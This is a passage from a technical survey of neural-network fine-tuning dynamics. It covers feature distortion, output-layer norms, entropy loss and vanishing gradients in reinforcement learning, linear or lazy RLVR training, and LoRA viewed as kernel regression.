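Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the network computes $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. The correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, and pretraining has found a perfect feature, $b=(1,1)$, so the network only needs $v=2$. Every training input is $(1,0)$, with target 2. Under gradient flow with a squared loss, the output on the new input $(0,1)$, which should also be 2, ends up as follows:

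| Starting value of $v$ | Full network | Linearised model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 2 (output layer trained first) | 2 | 2 |

All of these models fit the training input perfectly. When $v$ starts at 0, the feature part of the starting kernel is zero, so the linearised model trains only the output layer and predicts no distortion. The real network distorts its features as soon as $v$ grows. Stopping training early would not help, because the output on the new input rises from 0 to 1.25, which is the closest it gets to 2.

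Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. At every time during fine-tuning, the error $L_{\text{ood}}$ on test inputs from outside the training distribution satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\ge\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the output layer starts from its best value, and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features. The network has $k$ features, $w_\star$ is the correct linear rule, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest mean squared size of the test inputs along any direction. The angle $\theta$ compares the directions that the pretrained features use with those missing from the training data. The bound is informative only if the features are good and the output layer starts far from its best value. If the features are perfect and the angles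 meet mild conditions, training the output layer first removes the error.

The experiments used image classifiers and ten test sets that differ from the training data, for example photographs for a model trained on sketches. The average accuracies were:

| Training | Original distribution | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

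Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions were datasets that closely resemble the original data, as the theory would suggest. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted data raised full fine-tuning to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. On a dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted inputs by 0.0167. The features of shifted inputs moved less, as the linear theory predicts, but only by 11%, whereas in the theory some directions do not move at all. Training the output layer first reduced both movements by a factor of more than 15.

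SFT and DPO usually start from the pretrained $W$ rather than the random output layer that causes this kind of distortion. The theorem is therefore more relevant to adding a classifier to a language model than to training the model to be an assistant.

### The size of the output layer

Tomihari and Sato extended the explanation to transformers. One gradient step changes an embedding by

$$\Delta h_x=-\eta\sum_u J_xJ_{x_u}^{\top}W^{\top}g_u$$

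$W$ appears once in this formula but twice in the feature part of the kernel, which determines how the logits respond. Doubling $W$ while keeping the errors $g_u$ the same doubles the movement of the embeddings but quadruples the resulting change in the logits. The network can then produce a given change in the logits with half as much movement of the embeddings.

Training the output layer first makes $W$ larger, because once $W$ classifies most examples correctly, longer rows keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making the predictions more confident. On CB, a small dataset for recognising whether one statement follows from another, the norm of RoBERTa-base's output layer rose from 0.95 to 24.8, compared with only 0.96 in ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller errors left after the first stage and the lower learning rate that researchers typically use in the second both reduce how far the embeddings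 move.

Tomihari and Sato tested the role of the norm by rescaling $W$ before full fine-tuning. Larger norms almost always led to smaller changes in the embeddings. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between training methods because it changes the norm directly. At the same norm, the embeddings still changed less in models whose output layer had been trained first, so the norm of $W$ is only part of the explanation.

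They also measured the two parts of the kernel on CB. The output-layer part had a norm of 51.0. The feature part had a norm of 13.9 before ordinary fine-tuning and 7,250 after the output layer had been trained. This roughly 520-fold rise is reasonably close to the 680-fold rise that squaring the growth in $W$ would give. The change in the logits from the feature part was about 20% as large as the total change in ordinary fine-tuning, and 100% as large when the output layer was trained first.

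But the 100% does not depend on a large $W$. Training the output layer to its optimum makes the gradient for $W$ zero, so

$$\sum_u g_u h_{x_u}^{\top}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_u\langle h_x,h_{x_u}\rangle g_u=0$$

The output-layer part then contributes nothing to the next step, however large its kernel entries are. In LoRA training, for example, the feature part had a norm of only 1.51 after the first stage, yet its share of the update was still about 100%. The small penalty on $W$ that Tomihari and Sato used changes the cancellation only slightly. The feature part's share of an update therefore depends on the current errors as well as on the kernel.

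The larger norm can also make a classifier overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 64 percentage points when the output layer was trained first and 53 when it was not. Dividing all logits by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. The theory behind these results assumes the kernel regime and a single epoch of gradient descent, so it describes the start of fine-tuning better than the end.

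### One token favoured in every context

Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model samples token $y$ at context $c$ and the response receives weight $\hat r$. The output-layer part changes the log-probabilities at another context $c'$ by

$$\eta\,\hat r\,\langle h_{c'},h_c\rangle\,A(c')\,\big(e_y-\pi(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

with $A$ the softmax term from section 6. The largest entry of $e_y-\pi$ is always the one for $y$, and $A$ subtracts the same number from every entry, which leaves the order unchanged. Tomihari concludes that if no two hidden embeddings have a negative inner product, the output-layer part always favours the sampled token most. This holds at every context, provided $\hat r$ is positive. If the model earns a reward for opening a recipe with "Certainly", then "Certainly" also gains more log-probability than any other token in the middle of a proof. Only the feature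 part can correct this within the same step.

Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes answers less diverse. The model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them makes it more confident. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell throughout training, and answers to the same prompt became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's advantage over the SFT model also shrank when the comparison used the best of several answers from each, which suggests that part of the improvement came from concentrating on answers the SFT model could already produce.

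The step from the proposition to lost diversity is incomplete, however. The proposition concerns one sampled token with a positive weight. Averaged over everything the model might sample at a context with one-token answers, the push on the logit of token $v$ is

$$\pi_v\,(r_v-\bar r)$$

where $r_v$ is the token's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If every token earns the same reward, the average push is zero. With three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a reward of 1 for each pushes the first token's logit up by 0.4 in 60% of samples and down by 0.6 in the other 40%. Entropy falls at first only if likely tokens also tend to earn more. If only the third token earns a reward, entropy rises at first. Training long enough towards a single best answer reduces entropy in the end, but that happens whether the features are fixed or not.

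In one experiment, first-token entropy averaged 1.52 after one epoch on high-reward data and 2.44 after one epoch on low-reward data. This seems to support the role of positive rewards, but GRPO subtracts the average reward within each group of responses, so a prompt with uniformly high rewards does not produce more positive weights than one with uniformly low rewards. The two datasets may also differ in other ways that affect entropy.

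### How similar are hidden embeddings?

The condition on inner products is easier to test. Tomihari computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of different prompts, which has the same sign as their inner product:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.606 | 0.085 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.656 | 0.324 | 0.042 |

No pair had a negative inner product. But the measurements cover only 500 prompts and no response tokens, while the proposition requires the condition to hold at every position in every response. In the preference data from section 3, over 99% of the inner products in Llama-3-8B were positive, so the condition was nearly but not fully met.

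Similarity also varies a lot between model families. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports averages of around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia, again between different prompts but excluding the final layer. Even 0.2 is far above the level for random directions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also finds much higher similarities in transformers than between random vectors.

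Researchers disagree about what causes the similarity and whether it matters. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations based on word frequency, the training objective and the attention mechanism, and notes that some earlier conclusions depended on unreliable measures. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions out of hundreds account for most of the cosine similarity between tokens.

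It doesn't matter for the proposition whether a few dimensions or many produce the positive inner products, because the kernel uses the whole embedding. A few slightly negative pairs would also matter little, since each pair's effect is proportional to its inner product. The rogue dimensions matter more for Tomihari's further argument that, with such similar embeddings, effective learning has to come from the feature part. Suppose two embeddings have length one and a cosine of 0.6. The output-layer part then has eigenvalue 1.6 for learning what the two contexts should have in common and 0.4 for learning what should distinguish them. Training $W$ alone therefore still learns the difference, but four times more slowly than what they have in common.

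The proposition also doesn't determine how much of the total update comes from the output-layer part. Tomihari's experiments don't measure this during reinforcement learning. If the feature part is much larger, the sampled token may not be the one that gains most.

### Training the output layer first in reinforcement learning

Tomihari argues that $W$ should adapt early because it shapes the feature part. To check this, he divided the weights into groups and measured each group's distance from the SFT model during training as a fraction of its final distance. $W$ approached its final distance faster than any other group. This doesn't show that $W$ changes more than the other weights or contributes more to the result, because a group that moves slightly and then stops would also come first on this measure.

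Tomihari then tried training $W$ alone with reinforcement learning for one epoch before training all the weights, a method he calls classifier-first reinforcement learning. The first stage barely raised the reward. Once all the weights were trainable, the reward rose sharply, with the largest gain in the first epoch. Early in training, it was higher than with standard GRPO. The method also helped with RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

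Training only the output layer in the first stage recovered little of the improvement, which is direct evidence against using the last-layer model to predict this run. However, that stage lasted one epoch and used the same very small learning rate as full training, $10^{-7}$, so a better-tuned run on $W$ alone might have achieved more.

It is less clear why the first stage helps later. The method did not make the embeddings move less, so Kumar and colleagues' explanation does not apply. It also did not enlarge $W$, whose average row norm was 0.9892 after SFT and 0.9893 after the first stage. The rows that changed most belonged to the end-of-text marker and to words such as "Appendix" and "Supplementary", whereas standard GRPO mostly changed the rows of ordinary words. Tomihari suggests that these changes improve the feature part of the kernel. Computing that part before and after the first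 stage would test this. The larger changes to the end-of-text row might also change the length of answers, which could affect the reward more directly. The classifier-first runs also had an extra epoch of training, although only on $W$.

### A limit on reinforcement learning that needs no fixed features

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a result that holds whatever happens to the features. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, and let $\mathrm{STD}(x)$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. For rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of $L$ tokens,

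$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

where $\gamma$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits at any context in the response. In terms of the kernel, $\gamma^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K(c,c)$ over those contexts, and it includes both the output-layer part and the feature part. The bound holds at each step with the weights as they are at that moment.

A short argument shows why. Subtracting the average reward does not change the expected gradient, so

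$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

If all likely responses earn nearly the same reward, the first factor is almost always close to zero. The softmax keeps the other factor below $\sqrt2L\gamma$, so the gradient has norm at most $\sqrt2L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}(x)$, which is slightly stronger than the published bound.

Suppose a model gives the only correct one-token answer with probability 0.0001, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The standard deviation of the reward is then 0.02. Reinforcement learning pushes the correct token's logit up by 0.0002 on average, while SFT on the correct answer pushes it up by almost 1. The problem is therefore most serious when a developer wants to reverse something the model almost always does. It does not depend on the average reward, so it also affects prompts where the answers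 are uniformly good but imperfect.

The same bound applies to PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, at the start of each of its iterations. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can enlarge a small signal, but only if the sampled group contains a correct answer. In the example, a group of eight responses contains one less than 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, all the rewards are equal and the reward gives no update.

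Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. Reinforcement learning did worse relative to SFT on datasets with more such prompts. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT.

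These results could be due to a failure to find good answers rather than to small gradients. To rule this out, they trained small classifiers with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first taught each model several random labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some of the examples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas SFT did so quickly. They also proved that for a linear model with perpendicular inputs, where the features are fixed, reinforcement learning needs time of at least order $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT needs only order $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$.

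On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not improve it. Running SFT first raised the reward to 0.54. When SFT used only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the training steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT.

The theorem limits how much updates on a prompt can improve the model's answer to that prompt. Updates on other prompts can still change the answer through the kernel, and the bound does not determine the direction of that change. A large standard deviation does not guarantee a large gradient. The experiments used small models and did not use rewards learned from human feedback, but the theorem applies to a softmax language model of any size.

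## Whether reinforcement learning leaves representations nearly unchanged

Tomihari's account of lost diversity depends on how much of each update comes from changing features, which his experiments did not measure during reinforcement learning. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined the weights, outputs and activations of models trained with RLVR. Most conclude that these models stay close to where they started. Some call the training "linear" or "lazy", but they use these words for different things.

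### Four kinds of linearity

A claim that reinforcement learning is linear can mean any of the following:

1. Each weight moves at a constant speed, so plotting it against training steps gives a straight line.
2. The outputs are a linear function of the weights, as in the linearised model.
3. The eNTK stays constant.
4. The hidden embeddings and the activations in lower layers stay the same.

Only the second and third describe the kernel regime. The two-weight network $f=ab$ from section 4 shows that the first can hold without the others. Let both weights grow as $a=b=1+t$, with $a$ as the hidden feature and $b$ as the output layer.

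| | $t=0$ | $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Output | 1 | 4 (the linearised model gives 3) |
| Kernel | 2 | 8 |
| Hidden feature | 1 | 2 |

The kernel quadruples over this interval, but a plot of the output against time would look almost straight. A line fitted to $(1+t)^2$ over the same interval has an $R^2$ of 0.99.

The converse is also false. The linearised model is linear in its weights by definition, but with a squared loss its errors shrink exponentially, so its weights change more slowly as training continues. Fixed features also do not guarantee a constant kernel. When Tomihari and Sato trained only the output layer, the embeddings did not change, but the feature part of the kernel grew about 520-fold.

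### Weights that move in straight lines

The most extensive evidence for the first claim comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They compared 13 settings, 12 with reinforcement learning and one with SFT, on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values at successive checkpoints. They also tracked the log-probability of each token in solutions written by the starting model. In the main run, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, more than 70% of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The table gives medians for some of the settings.

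| Setting | Weights | Token log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Main run (GRPO) | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| Ten times the learning rate | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| SGD instead of AdamW | 0.810 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-8B, with no SFT beforehand | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to follow instructions | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| SFT | 0.426 | 0.344 |

An $R^2$ of 0.7 is a lenient standard, because a weight that made 64% of its total movement in the first fifth of a run and then levelled off exponentially would score 0.74. A weight that moved in random steps with no preferred direction would score about 0.44 on average. The SFT result is therefore about what random steps would give, while the reinforcement learning results do indicate a consistent direction.

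But the SFT run is a poor control because it used a different model and dataset from the main run, and a learning rate a thousand times higher. Wang and colleagues also calculated the percentages using only the weights that changed.

They used the other settings to exclude three explanations for the linearity. If small updates made the paths linear, a higher learning rate should have bent them, but the weights stayed about as linear even when accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Weights that changed by more than 5% also had an average $R^2$ above 0.7. AdamW's averaging of past gradients is not the main cause, since replacing AdamW with SGD made little difference. Earlier SFT is not necessary either, since the run without it was the most linear in the table.

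They attribute this to noise in the training signal. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct step can be penalised for a later mistake. Over many updates, these errors should cancel and leave a steady drift towards patterns that often succeed. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.426 to 0.582, less than 40% of the way to the main run's value, and fell again when they added more noise. Reversing signs also weakens the average gradient, so the noisy runs probably learned more slowly, and slower learning could itself have straightened their paths.

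### A theorem that assumes laziness

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the direction of the GRPO gradient. Let $\varphi_\theta(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and let $v$ be its average over the starting model's correct responses. Write $p$ for the current success rate and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the standard deviation of the reward. Then the expected gradient $g$ satisfies

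$$\Big\|g(\theta)-\frac{p}{\sigma}\,v\Big\|\le\frac{\|\Sigma\|+2\kappa}{\sigma}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|+O\big(\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the starting gradients among correct responses. At the start $\theta=\theta_0$, so the right-hand side is zero and the gradient is exactly $(p/\sigma)\,v$. It takes this form because the average of $\varphi$ over all responses is zero and only the correct ones earn a reward. If the weights stay close enough to the start, every later gradient points in nearly the same direction, $v$.

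The number $\kappa$ comes from the assumption that, for every response,

$$\|\varphi_\theta(y)-\varphi_{\theta_0}(y)\|\le\kappa\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|$$

with $\kappa\|\theta-\theta_0\|$ much smaller than one throughout training. This is a version of the fixed-gradient condition from section 4. The theorem therefore shows that lazy training can produce straight weight paths. It does not show that straight paths are a sign of lazy training, or that RLVR is lazy. To justify the assumption, the paper cites Malladi and colleagues, whose tests used supervised classification and had mixed results.

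The theorem also gives little support to the explanation based on noise. It concerns the expected gradient, which contains no sampling noise, and its bound weakens as the gradients of correct responses become more varied. Even if the direction is fixed, the speed can change. The factor $p/\sigma$ rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20% to 80%, so plain gradient descent would move the weights four times as fast.

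### Predicting weights before training reaches them

Extrapolation is a stronger test of the first claim than a fit to a finished run. Wang and colleagues drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 and extended it. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked when the line reached about step 900, then fell. When they alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones, the model reached an accuracy of 0.38 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach the same accuracy.

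Extrapolating the logits instead of the weights gave an accuracy of 0.446 on the same competition, compared with 0.419 for the trained model. A perfect forecast would have matched the trained model, so the higher accuracy suggests that the real run had stopped following a linear path. The paper reports that weights stop moving linearly near entropy collapse, when a model concentrates its probability on very few answers.

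*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolates in a similar way, but keeps only the dominant direction of change and fits a straight line to the movement along it. It also cites a rival method, NExt, whose developers dispute even the first claim. They argue that this dominant part need not evolve linearly, and they train a separate predictor for it.

### Most weights appear not to move

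Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30% of the weights. The pattern held for ten models and seven training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and were almost full-rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. They could still have a dominant direction, because one large component and many tiny ones can add up to a full-rank change.

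Numerical precision may explain part of the sparsity. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A single step of one millionth is too small to change a weight's rounded value, which would take about 60 such steps in the same direction. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) makes this argument. It says the sparsity results from a bias toward updates in certain directions and becomes visible because limited precision hides very small updates elsewhere.

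According to the same paper, RLVR mostly avoids the principal directions of the weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs most, while SFT targets them. The paper argues that the pretrained model's geometry steers updates into directions of low curvature. Low curvature would make the linearised model more accurate, because its error comes from curvature. But the sparsity of the updates alone does not make it more accurate, since changing a few weights can still alter the gradients of many others.

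### Comparing tuned models with their linearised versions

A direct test of the second claim needs the outputs as well as the weights. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) evaluated the linear formula at the final weights of published models, then computed the KL divergence between each tuned model and its linearised version.

| Starting model | Tuned model | Training | KL divergence | Unchanged weights |
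|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.052 | 79.3% |

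The linearised version fails completely for the two supervised models and comes much closer for the other four. Sparsity, as the last column shows, is a poor substitute for this test, because the supervised Klear model had more unchanged weights than DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet its linearised version was by far the worst.

The small values are hard to interpret because the paper does not report the KL divergence between each tuned model and its starting model. If reinforcement learning changed the predictions by only 0.06, a copy of the starting model would match the tuned one just as well. The close correlation the paper finds between the token log-probabilities of tuned and linearised models has the same weakness. A divergence of 0.06 is also not always negligible. If the figures are averages per token in nats, it is about the divergence between giving an answer probability 0.67 and giving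 it 0.5.

The contrast with SFT may also be due to how far training went rather than the kind of training. The first run in the table turned a mathematics model into a general reasoning model, which was probably a much larger change than those made by the later runs that started from the reasoning model. In section 5, some small SFT runs also came close to their linearised versions.

### Feature rotation and kernel change

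For the fourth claim, Nguyen and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after training. They found the main directions along which the activations vary, then measured the angle between the old and new directions and the change in each direction's strength. Both measures were consistently small for reinforcement learning and larger for SFT. However, both measures describe the activations as a group. If two prompts swapped embeddings, both would be exactly zero, although the model would treat each prompt like the other.

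The researchers tested the third claim on 256 samples and one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using gradients from its feed-forward layers only. For each pair of samples, they computed how much the kernel value changed relative to its starting size. Most changes after reinforcement learning were close to zero, while those after SFT varied much more. This is the most direct evidence that RLVR can take place in the kernel regime. But the paper shows the result only as a histogram, and one model trained on mathematics is a narrow basis for a general claim.

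Wang and colleagues found that activations in almost every layer changed linearly over time, with $R^2$ close to 1. A high $R^2$ doesn't mean the changes were small, since an activation that grew at a constant rate to twice its starting value would also have an $R^2$ of 1. In a representative layer, they traced most of the change in its output to changes in its input from earlier layers, rather than to changes in its own weights.

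### Do hard problems require leaving the lazy regime?

Nguyen and colleagues use laziness to explain why RLVR improves performance on easy problems more than on hard ones. They call this a primacy bias, meaning that features learned early in training hold back later learning.

The first experiments used a small classifier of handwritten digits, which made it possible to control how common each digit was in pretraining. In the main setting, the most common digit made up about 41% of the data and the rarest under 3%. The network was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct label. Coverage was the number of inputs the model got right at least once in several attempts.

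Further training on common digits or on an even mixture reduced the pretrained network's coverage. Training on rare digits raised coverage at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Networks with random starting weights showed no such fall. A more uneven pretraining set also delayed learning on rare digits, reduced the number of weights that changed and made the starting kernel less aligned with the correct labels. These results fit lazy training, but the alignment describes only the starting network, so it does not show whether the kernel stayed fixed.

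In the language-model experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained on mathematics problems for 512 steps. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts, with Qwen first.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 / 61.0 | 53.9 / 51.4 | 94.3 / 91.3 |
| All | 67.9 / 50.4 | 48.8 / 51.0 | 93.2 / 83.4 |
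| Hard only | 69.9 / 57.8 | 53.0 / 51.6 | 94.5 / 89.1 |
| Easy only (Qwen) | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on only the hard problems preserved coverage better than training on the full set of problems. The evidence that it extends coverage beyond the starting model is much weaker. Qwen's gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 amounts to one problem, Llama's coverage fell on two of the three tests, and the researchers did not repeat any run with a different random seed.

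When Qwen's training on hard problems was extended to 2,048 steps, the linearised version became less accurate and the model forgot some easy problems. The model also solved a growing number of problems that the starting model had never solved. Some increase is inevitable, because the starting score on these problems is zero by definition and the starting model might solve a few if given more attempts, but this does not explain why the number kept growing during training.

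Leaving the kernel regime may have made these new solutions possible, but longer training could explain both the departure and the solutions. The vanishing gradients described in section 7 also slow learning on hard problems, whether or not the features move. With 16 responses per problem, as in these runs, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields no correct response in 85% of groups. Nguyen and colleagues measured smaller gradients on harder problems. A linearised model can also fit hard examples if its kernel is invertible, but more slowly. Training on hard problems with a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values would help to distinguish these explanations.

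### Small changes with large effects

Two studies from 2026 use sparse dictionaries to examine activations. A sparse dictionary describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and try to identify what each one represents.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, built one dictionary for all 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so that each feature had the same meaning at every checkpoint. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 in layer 27, the last layer they studied. About ten features accounted for most of the change in that layer. The features that grew stronger mainly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas.

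These small changes had a large effect on the measured score. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, and the starting model usually omitted the marker. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers ignored formatting, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, compared with 30.8% after reinforcement learning. The output layer stayed fixed, so changing the hidden activations was enough to reproduce most of what short training achieved. Small changes in features are compatible with the linearised model, but a last-layer model cannot represent them.

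The results fit less well with straight-line movement. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. If the rest had happened evenly over the remaining 550 steps of the main run, a straight line fitted to the 13 checkpoints would have an $R^2$ of only about 0.37. The learning rate decayed in this run, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly kept theirs constant, which may explain some of the difference.

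By one measure, the change involved more than a few features. The overlap between the sets of features active before and after training fell from 1 to 0.716, which Du and colleagues describe as a turnover of about 28%. Their dictionary of features left about half the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed other changes.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen models and one Llama model with SFT and GRPO on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For each checkpoint, they built a single dictionary of features covering both that checkpoint and the starting model, then looked for features that belonged mainly to one of the two. SFT produced many such features, while GRPO produced few. The 50 most distinctive features stayed largely the same from one checkpoint to the next under SFT, but changed almost completely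 under GRPO until near the end of training.

The continual reordering of the top 50 features is weak evidence of large changes in representation, though it seems to conflict with the small, orderly drift in the other study. Shi and colleagues examined only the middle layer, where Du and colleagues found very little change. If nearly all features are about equally strong in both models, tiny differences determine which 50 come first, and the list can change completely while the representation hardly changes. Building a new dictionary at each checkpoint adds more variation. The comparison with SFT is also confounded because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high.

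### What is known about RLHF

Almost all of these measurements concern RLVR, mostly on mathematics and code. Even the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following run used constraints that a program could check. Wang and colleagues say it remains open whether RLHF with a learned reward model shows the same linear dynamics. None of the comparisons with linearised models or kernel measurements in this section covers that kind of RLHF either.

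Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse weight changes under DPO, a preference-based training method, as well as under reinforcement learning. But the experiments of Im and Li and of Razin and colleagues, described in sections 2 and 3, suggest that changes in the embeddings matter in DPO.

A reward model usually scores a whole response, just as a program that checks the final answer does. If noisy credit for individual tokens makes RLVR weights move in straight lines, RLHF weights should too. Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints during an RLHF run and fitting lines to the weights. To test for the kernel regime, they would also need to compare the tuned model with both its linearised version and its starting model.

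## Low-rank adaptation as kernel regression

Fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model can take over 100 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026). Many developers instead use LoRA, which often trains less than 1% as many parameters and reaches a similar accuracy. Kernel theory suggests the accuracy may be similar because LoRA leaves the model's starting kernel almost unchanged.

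### What LoRA trains

Let $M_0$ be a pretrained weight matrix inside the transformer, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. (The letter $W$ still means the output layer.) LoRA freezes $M_0$ and replaces it with

$$M=M_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number. The rank $r$ is small. At the start $B$ is zero and $A$ is random, so the product is zero and the model begins exactly at its pretrained weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

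Malladi and colleagues initialise $A$ to zero and $B$ randomly in their definition, but do the reverse in their proof. The formulas below follow the proof, which matches usual practice, and omit the constant $\alpha/r$ except where it matters.

Developers often attach LoRA only to matrices inside the transformer blocks, which leaves $W$ frozen. The output-layer part of the kernel is then zero, so the last-layer model predicts no change, and all learning happens through the feature part.

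### A random projection of the gradient

Suppose the matrix receives an input vector $x$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to $Mx$. The gradient for the full matrix is $\delta x^{\top}$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two factors are

$$\nabla_B f=\delta\,(Ax)^{\top},\qquad \nabla_A f=B^{\top}\delta\,x^{\top}$$

The second is zero at the start because $B$ is zero. The first is the full gradient with $x$ replaced by $Ax$, which contains $r$ random combinations of its $n$ entries. The matrix therefore contributes these amounts to the kernel between two inputs:

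$$K_{\text{full}}=\langle\delta,\delta'\rangle\langle x,x'\rangle,\qquad K_{\text{LoRA}}=\langle\delta,\delta'\rangle\langle Ax,Ax'\rangle$$

If the entries of $A$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/r$, the average of $\langle Ax,Ax'\rangle$ over random draws is exactly $\langle x,x'\rangle$. For two unit-length inputs with an inner product of 0.6, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.36/r}$. A model has many weight matrices, each with its own random $A$, so the errors partly cancel. The last column below assumes that 224 matrices, the number in the blocks of Llama-2-7B, contribute equally.

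| Rank | Typical error, one matrix | Typical error, average of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.019 |
| 256 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Malladi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result that random projections roughly preserve inner products. If the squared lengths of all the vectors $x$ and $\delta$ are at most $c$, then for $N$ training examples and one matrix

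$$\Pr\big[\text{some kernel entry is off by at least } c^2\epsilon\big]\le 4N^2e^{-(\epsilon^2-\epsilon^3)\,r/4}$$

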